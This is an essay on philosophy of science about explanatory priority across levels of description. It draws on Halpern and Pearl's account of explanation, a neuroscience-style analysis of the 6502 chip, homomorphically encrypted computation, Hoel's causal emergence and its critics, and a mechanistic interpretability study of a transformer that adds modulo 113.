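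According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that the host's desire for a shadow of that length, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. This seems right, since the desire came before the tower and is an ordinary cause of it. People can ask two different questions about the tower, but their interests don't make the shadow a cause of its height.

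### Explaining only what someone doesn't know

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define explanation, but not causation, relative to what a person knows. They borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos for years, but not what asbestos does, needs to hear how it causes cancer, while someone who already knows what asbestos does needs to hear about his job.

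Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables linked by equations, with one equation for each mechanism. Factors outside the model set some of the values, and the equations then determine the rest. A full setting of these outside factors is a context. The explainer's knowledge is represented by K, the set of contexts she considers possible. A fact X explains E relative to K if it meets four conditions:

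1. E is true in every context in K, so she already accepts what she wants explained.
2. In every context in K where X is true, X is a sufficient cause of E.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no part of X meets the second condition by itself.
4. X is true in at least one context in K and false in at least one other, so she hasn't ruled it out but doesn't know it yet.

Roughly, X is a sufficient cause of E if both are true and E would have been false had X been different, perhaps with certain other variables held at chosen values.

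Suppose a forest has burned down, and the fire could have been caused by lightning alone or by two arsonists only if both dropped matches. An investigator considers three contexts possible: both arsonists dropped matches and there was no lightning, only the first did and lightning struck, or only the second did and lightning struck. The forest burned in all three, as condition 1 requires. "The first arsonist dropped a match" fails condition 2 because it's also true in a context where lightning burned the forest. "Both arsonists dropped matches" meets condition 2 because it's true in only one context and caused the fire there. Neither half meets condition 2 alone, which satisfies condition 3, and the investigator doesn't yet know whether the full statement is true, which satisfies condition 4.

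If she then learns that there was no lightning, only one context remains. The arsonists still caused the fire, but telling her so no longer explains anything to her.

Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. For example, Victoria is tanned, and someone suggests this is because she went on holiday to the Canary Islands. The holiday fails condition 2, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have got her tan at a salon. If the explainer thinks it 90% likely that the islands were sunny, given that Victoria went there and is tanned, the holiday is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9.

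A fact can have high goodness and still explain very little. If the investigator thinks there is a tiny chance that the forest burned in some gas other than oxygen, the presence of oxygen becomes a very good partial explanation of the fire. Explanatory power is therefore measured separately. It is the probability, given the proposed explanation, that a fire would occur and that the explanation would account for it, as assessed before anyone knew about the fire. Oxygen scores low on this measure and a dropped match scores high.

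Sometimes the explainer doesn't know the causal model either. K is then a set of model-context pairs, and an explanation combines a piece of causal information with a fact. The causal information narrows down the models, and the fact must be a cause in every remaining pair where it's true.

### The technician and the accountant

Someone presses 7, +, 5 and = on a calculator, and a technician and an accountant both ask why it shows 12 rather than 13.

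The technician watched the keys and recorded every voltage during this one calculation, but he has no circuit diagram and doesn't know that the device adds. For all he knows, it ignores the first number, doubles the second and adds 2, which also makes 12. "The first number was 7" is a cause of the 12 if the device adds, but not if it ignores the first number. The fact therefore fails condition 2 by itself, and more voltages couldn't help him because he already has them all. It passes once someone tells him that the device adds.

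The accountant knows that the device adds, but not whether it works in binary or decimal digits. Telling her that it adds explains nothing, because that's true in every case she considers possible. But the statement "the adder's four output wires held 0010, a 2 for the units" meets all four conditions. If the device works in decimal, this is a cause of the 12, since 0011 would have produced 13. The statement is false if the device works in binary, because the same wires would have held 1100.

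The arithmetical description explains something to the technician, who learns nothing from more voltages, while the accountant learns from the voltages but not from the arithmetic. If explanatory priority depends on what a description adds to a person's knowledge, then a different description has priority for each of them, even though they are looking at the same display.

The definition needs a small change to handle the technician's case. Condition 4 requires the fact to be unknown even when the causal information is new, but the technician already knows that the first number was 7. The same condition would exclude the asbestos explanation for someone who already knows about Mr Johansson's job, although Halpern and Pearl clearly want to allow it. They could instead require that the fact, the causal information, or both be new.

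Suppose someone now gives the technician the circuit diagram. The diagram and the laws of electronics together imply that the device adds, so it adds in every case consistent with what he knows. According to the definition, "it adds" then explains nothing to him. But he may not know what the thousands of transistors in the diagram do together. The definition represents his knowledge as a set of possible cases, which treats him as knowing everything that follows from what he knows. It therefore accounts for facts he lacks, but not for conclusions he hasn't worked out.

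### Every transistor, but no adder

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system whose relevant facts were all known. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain with three behaviours, the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied popular neuroscience methods to it.

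One method was the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. To adapt it to a chip, the experimenters forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but this doesn't affect the result. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition and aren't specific to any game. The lesions do reveal real dependence, since disabling certain transistors stops one game and not the others. But which transistors are among the 186 depends on which three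 games the researchers chose. To explain why a lesion stops only Donkey Kong, someone might have to say that the transistor belongs to a circuit that only that game's opening instructions use. This explanation requires the concepts of a circuit and an instruction, which a record of transistor states doesn't contain.

The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five examples directly helped set that brightness. The researchers also used a statistical test of whether activity in one region of the chip predicts activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store data, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six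 signals, some of the signals closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it computes.

Electrical engineering students learn a much more useful description, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and, for example, adds the numbers in two registers. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

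The study leaves open whether someone could discover this description from the wiring. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game and couldn't control which instructions the chip was running. They also note that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip had any. It is much easier to test a guess that some group of transistors is an adder than to find the right group without the guess. A one-bit adder has three inputs, counting the carry, so the test has only eight cases.

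The simulation, however, ran the games correctly without the higher-level description, since it contained no statement about adders. Complete lower-level facts and a fast computer can therefore be enough for prediction, even when nobody using them can say what the machine is doing.

### Arithmetic in code

The 6502 is hard to understand, but no known law of mathematics or physics makes its adders infeasible to find. Encryption can create a stronger barrier to understanding.

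A toy version of RSA encryption encrypts a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. The number 3 becomes 27, and 5 becomes 26, because 125 is three 33s with 26 left over. A computer that holds only 27 and 26 can multiply them and keep the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 9. Encrypting 15 also gives 9, so the computer has in effect multiplied 3 by 5 without ever holding 3, 5 or 15. Anyone could crack this version by trying all 33 possibilities, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Fully homomorphic encryption extends the idea from multiplication to any computation, so a whole program can run in encrypted form and produce a result that only someone with the key can read.

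In October 2025, Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, used such programs to argue that complete physical knowledge may not be enough. Her post is about minds, but part of the argument works for any program:

1. The physical state of a computer fixes the higher-level facts about what it is computing.
2. With a secure encryption scheme, nobody who lacks the key can recover those facts from the physical state in a feasible amount of time, even with a quantum computer. "Feasible" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.
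3. Someone could therefore know every physical fact about the computer and still have no feasible way to work out what it is computing.

The first premise is supervenience. The second premise is unproven and requires at least that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Taylor notes that researchers are working on schemes to resist quantum computers, and that people generally believe such schemes are possible.

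One might object that somebody must have generated the key, so a complete history of the universe would contain it. Taylor answers that finding the key this way requires a record of the past, which knowledge of the present state doesn't efficiently provide. She adds that a computer could in principle have started in the right encrypted state by chance, in which case nobody would ever have had a key.

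Suppose a calculator works entirely on encrypted numbers. Its owner enters an encrypted 7 and an encrypted 5, and decrypts the result as 12. "It added 7 and 5" explains why she got 12 rather than 13. A technician who knew every voltage and the full circuit diagram could simulate the device and predict its encrypted output exactly, but he couldn't feasibly tell that the output stood for 12. He would have all the physical facts about the device and lack only the computing power to break the encryption.

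Salmon (1978) asked an audience of philosophers to suppose they had the knowledge of Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows all of nature's regularities and the exact state of the universe at one moment. Discussions of the demon usually assume it can also work out everything that follows from this knowledge. If the encryption is secure, a demon that had this knowledge but could only do feasible computations would be no better off than the technician.

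### What if the encrypted program is a mind?

Taylor draws a much larger conclusion, which requires further assumptions about consciousness. She assumes that a program on a digital computer can be conscious, and that it would still be conscious if someone encrypted it and kept the key nearby, a thought experiment she credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Moving the key a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away shouldn't affect the program's consciousness, and neither should destroying the key. If all this is right, an encrypted mind can know its own beliefs although no outside observer could feasibly work them out from physics.

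She sees three possibilities. Either no feasible computation could recover such a mind's beliefs even from all the facts about reality, or reality has more computing power than physics, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. She finds the first the least intuitive and accepts that one of the other two is probably true, which would make strict physicalism false. But she says she doesn't know what to think.

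A commenter, J Bostock, finds the first possibility the most intuitive, and sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. This is a good objection to Taylor's larger conclusion. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors even if nobody can find them, and few people would conclude that reality must store the factors separately. Taylor argues that an encrypted mind, unlike a number, already has access to the relevant facts and can check them, but this difference matters only if the encrypted program is a mind.

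Bostock also suggests that the encryption might not hide much. It is a reversible map from one set of states to another, so an observer who can build a causal model of an ordinary brain might be able to build the same model of an encrypted one, once she finds the right abstractions. Taylor replies that if the encryption is secure, finding the right abstractions is infeasible. Taylor seems right, since an efficient method for finding them would break the encryption.

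Another commenter, Adele Lopez, thinks that consciousness is a distraction and proposes using the example of a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and reasons about them instead. She doubts that the physical state fixes a unique set of higher-level facts, because many maps might connect the two, including very contrived ones. She would choose among them by complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies the map. Taylor answers that she was mainly concerned with beliefs anyway, and that she assumes there is a real map, even if nobody knows it.

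Lopez's doubt affects the narrower argument too, because if nothing determines what the computer is calculating, the technician isn't failing to calculate anything. But her preference for simple maps seems to remove most of the problem. In the toy system, cubing 15 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33 gives 9, which is a simple reason to say that 9 stands for 15.

### What stays the same for everyone?

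Many philosophers would say that the technician and the accountant differ only in what it is useful to tell them. General relativity explains why the sun bends starlight, and its equations may enlighten a physicist but mean nothing to a layperson. Salmon and Carl Hempel, who developed one of the main theories of scientific explanation, accepted this but thought explanation has a core that doesn't depend on any audience.

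The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways explanation might depend on people's interests. Interests affect which fact people want explained, and this is compatible with the traditional theories. Those theories face a problem only if, once that fact has been fully specified, whether something explains it still depends on someone's interests.

Kitcher and Salmon think that van Fraassen's theory allows too much, because it places no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" between the positions of the stars and the time of a person's death, and the stars would then explain the death. Van Fraassen can reply that current science is part of the background and rules astral influence out. But scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true and still dispute whether it explains something, and accepted science doesn't help settle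 that dispute. Arguments about the peg are like this, since both sides accept the facts about its geometry and its particles.

Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause fits the objective view better because it mentions a model and a context but no agent. The agent's knowledge only determines which possible causes would be informative.

Even so, someone has to choose the variables in the model. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube would cause this, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons she can't identify. If the model treats those reasons as outside factors, the missing picture may have no full explanation, but if she adds a variable for "the unknown fault", that variable can explain it. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain mysterious events, or naming a cluster of symptoms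 so that the name can serve as an explanation. Franklin-Hall's "scarlet rather than cyan" raises a similar problem.

Once the variables and the contrast are fixed, counterfactual dependence is the same for everyone. A different first number would have changed the calculator's answer, but a slightly different voltage would not have. These facts determine whether the voltages add anything to the arithmetical explanation, so this half of a priority claim doesn't depend on what the explainer knows.

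People do differ in which contrast they care about and which true description is new to them. The reversal between the technician and the accountant comes from the second difference. If the accountant forgot that the device adds, she would need to be told again, but the calculator would not have changed. It therefore seems better to judge priority by what each description would explain to someone who knew neither, rather than by what a particular person already knows.

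The other half of a priority claim is that the lower-level description leaves something unexplained. Whether it does depends on how much computation the explainer can do, but the answer needn't vary from person to person. If the encryption is secure, nobody who lacks the key and is limited to feasible computation can explain the owner's 12 from the voltages, however many physical facts they know. A demon with unlimited computation could work out from the voltages that the device had added 7 and 5. For the demon, the arithmetical description would no longer have priority, although the exact voltages would still make no difference to the device's answer.

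## Can the best level of description be found by calculation?

Philosophers who argue about pegs and dominoes mostly use judgement to decide which details matter. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to replace some of that judgement with calculation. In 2013 he and two colleagues published a theory of causal emergence, which gives each level of description a score intended to measure how strong the causal relationships at that level are. If a higher level scores more than the lowest one, the system shows causal emergence. Hoel (2016) compares this to a map that is more informative than the territory.

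### Scoring a level in bits

Hoel calls the score effective information. To measure it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average number of bits of information that the next state gives about the state she set. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

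Hoel's *A primer on causal emergence* gives a simple example. If a bulb is on whenever its switch is up and off whenever the switch is down, the score is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light 20% of the time when the switch is up, the score drops to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions, each with its own brightness, scores 8 bits. Uncertainty lowers the score, whether because one state may lead to several others at random or because several states may lead to the same one.

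Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of 1/3 each. From state 4, it never leaves. We can get the same number more easily by calculating how much we learn about the next state from the state she set.

1. The experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time. Each state then also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
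2. If she set state 4, no uncertainty remains. If she set one of the others, three outcomes are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.
3. On average, ¾ × 1.585 = 1.19 bits remain. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

The higher-level description treats states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state, A. The system then has two states, and each always leads to itself. The experimenter sets A half the time and state 4 half the time, and the next state identifies which one she set. The higher level therefore scores 1 bit, 0.19 bits more than the lower level.

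Hoel explains the gain by analogy with error correction, which lets a phone recover a clear signal from a noisy channel. The random movement among states 1, 2 and 3 is like noise, and grouping those states removes it.

### Two scores from two experiments

In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the gain a "normalization issue". The two scores come from experiments in which the states occur in different proportions. State 4 occurs a quarter of the time in the low-level experiment but half the time in the high-level one, where the other three states each occur 1/6 of the time.

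If the low-level experimenter also uses those proportions (1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2), her uncertainty about the next state starts at 1.79 bits and falls to an average of 0.79 bits once she takes into account which state she set. The low level then scores 1 bit as well. If the high-level experimenter instead sets A three quarters of the time, as setting the four states equally often implies, the high level scores only 0.81 bits.

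Aaronson's own example has eight states and no randomness. Seven states lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. The low level scores about 0.54 bits and the grouped version scores 1 bit, but the difference again vanishes when the proportions match. With matching proportions, no higher level can score more than the lowest one, because the exact state determines the group.

Hoel replies that ordinary experiments would make no sense if they had to match the proportions. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, someone would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic states that realize each. The strength of the relationship would then depend on facts about atoms that have nothing to do with switches. Hoel also sent Aaronson a five-page response, but Aaronson stood by the argument in his post.

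Hoel is right that people test a switch by flipping it up and down about equally often. But each flip also puts the switch's atoms into some arrangement, so the experiment is a low-level one too, in which each arrangement occurs in some proportion of the trials. The 0.19 bits in the four-state example therefore reflect a difference between two experimental designs and don't show that the group has causal power that its members lack. Hoel thinks a stronger criticism would be that nobody has proved that effective information is the only correct measure of causation.

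Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, not because of the Standard Model of particle physics. But he denies that such statements pose any difficulty for reductionists.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of causation. Hoel's measure relies on interventions, and Dewhurst thinks an interventionist account like Woodward's supports claims about causal explanation but not about new causal powers. Grouping a system's states changes only its description. He still thinks the measure is valuable, because it identifies systems whose behavior people can predict better from a coarse description than from a detailed one they could not keep track of.

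Biologists have used the measure in roughly this way. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field, Klein and colleagues applied it to networks of interacting proteins from more than 1,800 species and generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. This difference could be an interesting fact about how these networks are organized even if Aaronson is right.

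### Groups whose members behave differently

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 in the four-state system seems harmless because they have identical effects. But maximizing effective information can also merge states that have different effects.

Suppose a system has three states. State 1 leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. State 2 leads to states 1 and 2 with 40% probability each, and to state 3 with 20%. State 3 leads only to itself. The three-state description scores 0.73 bits, and merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.76, the highest of any grouping. In the merged description, the group leads to state 3 10% of the time. That figure is wrong for both states in the group, since state 1 never leads to state 3 and state 2 does so 20% of the time.

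The 10% is an average, like the 14% cancer risk for the smokers who inhale two different carcinogens. Hoel's method sets a group by setting each of its members equally often, so the average depends on the experimenter's choice as well as on the system. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrate the same problem with total cholesterol. If the two main kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect until someone specifies the mix of the two. By the standard of proportionality, the merged description leaves out a detail that matters, yet Hoel's method gives it the highest score.

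### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel says in *Now published* that his original mathematics had "holes and flaws". One of them appears in a system of two blocks of four states each, where the system always moves to a random state in the same block. The system scores 1 bit whether it is described by its eight states or its two blocks, even though grouping each block into a single state looks like an ideal case of causal emergence.

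Hoel's revision in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) starts from two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would occur if the system had been in some other state. Hoel combines the two into a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the whole system. He also gives an information-theoretic version, which equals effective information divided by log₂ n, the maximum for a description with n states.

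| Description of the four-state system | Effective information | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 all separate | 0.81 bits | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 grouped, 3 and 4 separate | 0.92 bits | 0.58 |
| 1, 2 and 3 grouped, 4 separate | 1 bit | 1 |

Hoel now follows a path from the lowest level upwards and credits each level with what it adds to the score. In this example, the four separate states contribute 0.41, the first grouping adds 0.17 and the second adds 0.42. The low level therefore keeps a share of the credit. In his original theory, the highest-scoring level excluded the others, which reversed the direction of Kim's exclusion argument but kept the exclusion.

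Hoel also discards any grouping that misrepresents how the system changes over time. He starts the system in each possible state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and requires the probabilities to agree exactly. This rules out the merged description of the three-state system, which gives the wrong probability at the first step.

He reports that the new gains survive Aaronson's objection, because they can appear even when the high-level proportions come directly from grouping the low-level ones. In the two-block example, the blocks are the same size, so the proportions already match and both levels carry 1 bit. The revised score divides that 1 bit by the maximum each description could carry, which is 3 bits for the eight-state description and 1 bit for the two-state one. The scores are therefore 1/3 and 1, and the whole gain comes from the division.

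Dividing in this way lowers the score of any description that draws distinctions that make no difference to what happens next, which is close to what proportionality requires. But the low-level description has to predict the exact next state, whereas the high-level one only has to predict the next block, and a less specific prediction is easier to make with certainty.

A fairer comparison explains the same outcome at both levels. In the four-state system, we can ask why the next state will be in the group {1, 2, 3} rather than state 4. Being in state 1 now is sufficient for this, but it isn't necessary. Two of the three other states also lead to the group, so its necessity is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Being in the group now is both sufficient and necessary. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. Many arrangements of the particles in the room would have produced that reading, but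 only one room temperature would have.

So the higher level does keep an advantage here, but the figure of 1/3 assumes that all three other states are relevant alternatives. If the only alternative is state 4, being in state 1 also has a necessity of 1. This is the same difficulty as in Franklin-Hall's "scarlet rather than cyan", and the calculation can't resolve it because someone has to choose the alternatives first.

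Checking every grouping also becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, eight in 4,140, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Hoel proposes shortcuts that estimate the gains without checking them all, but even these require the full table of probabilities of moving between low-level states.

### Levels that need no help from below

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for self-contained levels rather than the level with the strongest causes. Their example is a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, and once those are known, the electron spins in the transistors make no difference to c.

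Let X be the sequence of low-level states and Z the sequence of high-level ones. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is the amount of information that one sequence carries about another. In words, someone who knows the high-level history can't improve her predictions of the high-level future by learning the low-level details. Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 in the four-state system passes this test. Merging states 1 and 2 in the three-state system fails it, because someone who learns that the system is in state 2 should expect state 3 to follow 20% of the time, and someone who learns that it is in state 1 should not expect it at all.

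Rosas and colleagues define causal closure separately from informational closure. They group high-level histories that lead to the same forecast of the high-level future, then group low-level histories by the same criterion. The high level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, which means that every difference affecting the forecast appears in the high-level history. They prove that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed.

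Closure alone doesn't rule out uninteresting levels. A part of a system that is pure noise, like a series of coin tosses, is closed because nothing in the system's past helps predict the next toss. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing the classes of histories, which they treat as the states of a simple computing machine. Coin tosses yield a machine with only one state, so it computes nothing.

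The only thing about the four-state system's history that affects its future is whether it is in state 4, so this method yields the same two-state machine at both levels. On the account of Rosas and colleagues, the two levels therefore carry out the same computation, whereas Hoel's theory assigns a large gain to the higher level.

Hoel objects that closure identifies accurate summaries without showing that they contribute anything. If each of eight states leads only to itself, grouping them into the first four and the last four gives a perfectly closed description, but it adds nothing because the low-level description already has no uncertainty.

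Hoel's objection matters to someone who wants to know where the causal strength is, but less to someone who wants an explanation. If we ask why this system is in the first half of its states now, "because it was in the first half a moment ago" is a complete answer, and the exact state adds nothing to it. Closure is therefore a precise test of whether the lower level adds anything to the higher-level explanation, at least when we are explaining the higher level's own future. That is one half of explanatory priority. The other half is whether the lower level leaves something unexplained, which closure doesn't test.

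### Which level is conscious?

Effective information originated in work on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness. According to the theory, a conscious system as a whole has causal power beyond the separate powers of its parts. Grasso, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) use principles from the theory to argue that predicting what a system will do is different from identifying what caused what.

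They illustrate the method with simulated frogs. One kind has two central neurons, each of which detects small bugs on one side. A large predator sets off both neurons, and the frog jumps over it. To test whether the pair works as a single mechanism, the researchers calculate how probable its cause and effect are given that both neurons fired. They then cut the mechanism into independent parts and calculate again. The causal strength, α, is the difference made by the cut that changes the result least. It is above zero for this frog but zero for two half-frogs, each with one neuron, that happen to sit side by side, even though both neurons fire and both animals escape.

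Grasso and colleagues also calculate α for the same system at different levels of detail. Their example has three connected units, which could stand for small columns of brain cells. Combining two inputs into one raises α for a particular cause from 0.46 to 0.56. Treating each unit as having two possible states instead of three raises it from 0.28 to 0.41. Doubling the length of a short time step raises it from 0 to 0.28. They accept that the coarser descriptions can't predict the system any better.

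Integrated information theory adds a rule, the exclusion postulate, to choose the level at which a system is conscious. A researcher would calculate the irreducible causal power of a brain for single neurons and groups of neurons, over milliseconds and longer intervals. According to the theory, only the level with the highest value is conscious. Grasso and colleagues don't apply this rule to their examples, which concern only what caused what.

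Hoel, who was Tononi's student, describes exclusion as perhaps the most controversial of the theory's postulates and cites the philosopher Tim Bayne's criticism of the theory's foundations. The main difficulty is that ranking the levels doesn't establish that only the top one counts. If groups of neurons scored 0.56 and single neurons 0.55, a slight change in the brain could reverse the order, and the theory would then imply that consciousness had moved to a different level. The arithmetic doesn't require choosing a single level, and Hoel's revised theory uses a similar calculation but lets several levels contribute.

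Defenders of the theory can reply that the postulate comes from reflecting on experience, which seems to have one definite content and one definite pace. That would be a reason to expect a single conscious level, but it wouldn't show that the level with the highest score is the right one. Defenders also have to justify treating all states as equally likely. They do so by appealing to the system's own point of view, but as Hoel notes, this justification depends on accepting the theory's postulates.

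### Causal strength, prediction and explanation

Effective information and α both measure causal strength, which differs from predictability. Grasso and colleagues describe two neurons that receive the same input, but only one of them drives a third neuron. Recording either one is enough to predict the third, but stimulating the one that doesn't drive it has no effect on it. Closure, by contrast, is a condition on prediction. Rosas and colleagues say it supports causal conclusions only if the low-level description includes everything relevant.

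None of these scores measures how well a level explains something, because that depends on what is being explained. Effective information gives a calculator one score at the level of voltages and another at the level of digits. The level with the higher score can't be the best one for explaining both why the display shows 12 rather than 13 and why the 12 is faint. The score is an average over everything the calculator could do, while each question is about only one aspect of its behavior.

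A method from Rosas and colleagues comes closer, because the researcher first chooses a high-level variable to predict and then sorts the low-level histories by what they imply about it. The method ignores small changes in voltage if she chooses the number on the display, but takes the battery into account if she chooses the brightness. She still has to know which variable to choose, and for a device like the encrypted calculator, she couldn't feasibly sort the histories without the key.

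## What does a neural network's algorithm explain that its weights do not?

Researchers with a copy of an ordinary neural network can read and change every number in it, yet they can rarely say how it arrives at its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe an exception in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a small network that they trained to add. They know its weights exactly and its algorithm in some detail, which makes it a good test case for explanatory priority.

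### A clock with 113 hours

The network adds modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest to test it.

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it has only one layer. It turns its input into lists of numbers, then repeatedly multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. It has about 227,000 weights. It also has 512 neurons, units that each add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A neuron's output for a particular input is called its activation. Four attention heads bring information about the two input numbers together in one place. At the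 end, the network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score and outputs the answer with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in thousands of small steps to raise the scores of correct answers.

A list of the weights and activations is a mechanistic description of the network. An algorithmic description uses variables that mean something for the task, such as "the sum". Researchers call the study of networks' inner workings "mechanistic interpretability", but the name doesn't specify which kind of description they produce. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the field as moving from learned weights to algorithms that people can read. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts the weights at Marr's lowest level, hardware, and says that researchers already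 know essentially everything about that level. On this view, researchers lack the algorithm.

### Adding by turning round a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. It places each number on a circle. A number n becomes the pair cos(wn) and sin(wn), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. The angle w is k/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
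2. It adds the angles for the two inputs, a and b. The attention heads and neurons combine the coordinates according to two trigonometric identities, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It compares the result with every possible answer c, using a third identity: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is less than 1 otherwise.
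4. It adds up the cosines from the five frequencies to get each answer's score.

For 60 + 70 at frequency 14, each step of 1 turns the point by about 44.6°. Ignoring whole turns, 60 is at 156.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. The first identity gives (−0.914 × −0.468) − (0.405 × −0.884) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The two angles add up to 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°, the angle for 17. The procedure needs no step that subtracts 113, because counting up by 113 at this frequency takes exactly 14 full turns, which puts 130 and 17 at the same point.

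One frequency is not enough to pick out the answer clearly, as the cosines for a few candidates show.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

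At frequency 14, 25 scores almost as high as 17, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn. At frequency 35, the same eight steps end nearly on the opposite side of the circle. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, each 16 away from 17, and they score only about half as much as 17. The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, but it separates the answers the same way.

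### Evidence from fits and ablations

Nanda and colleagues first examined the weights that hold the network's initial numbers for each input. They used a Fourier transform to split these numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

They then checked whether the neurons compute what the second step requires. If they do, ten weighted sums of the activations should be proportional to the cosine and sine of w(a + b) at the five frequencies. The predicted functions accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation in these ten sums. A weighted sum of the five cosines in the third step accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

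A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on these quantities, so the researchers also did ablations, in which they removed or replaced parts of the computation. They measured the effect on the network's loss, which is zero if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1, and 4.73 if it spreads the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss on test sums |
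|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with simple one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the parts included in the algorithm made the network perform worse than a uniform guess, while removing most of the other parts made it perform slightly better. This is much stronger evidence than Jonas and Kording got from lesioning a microprocessor, because Nanda and colleagues had a specific hypothesis about what each part was for.

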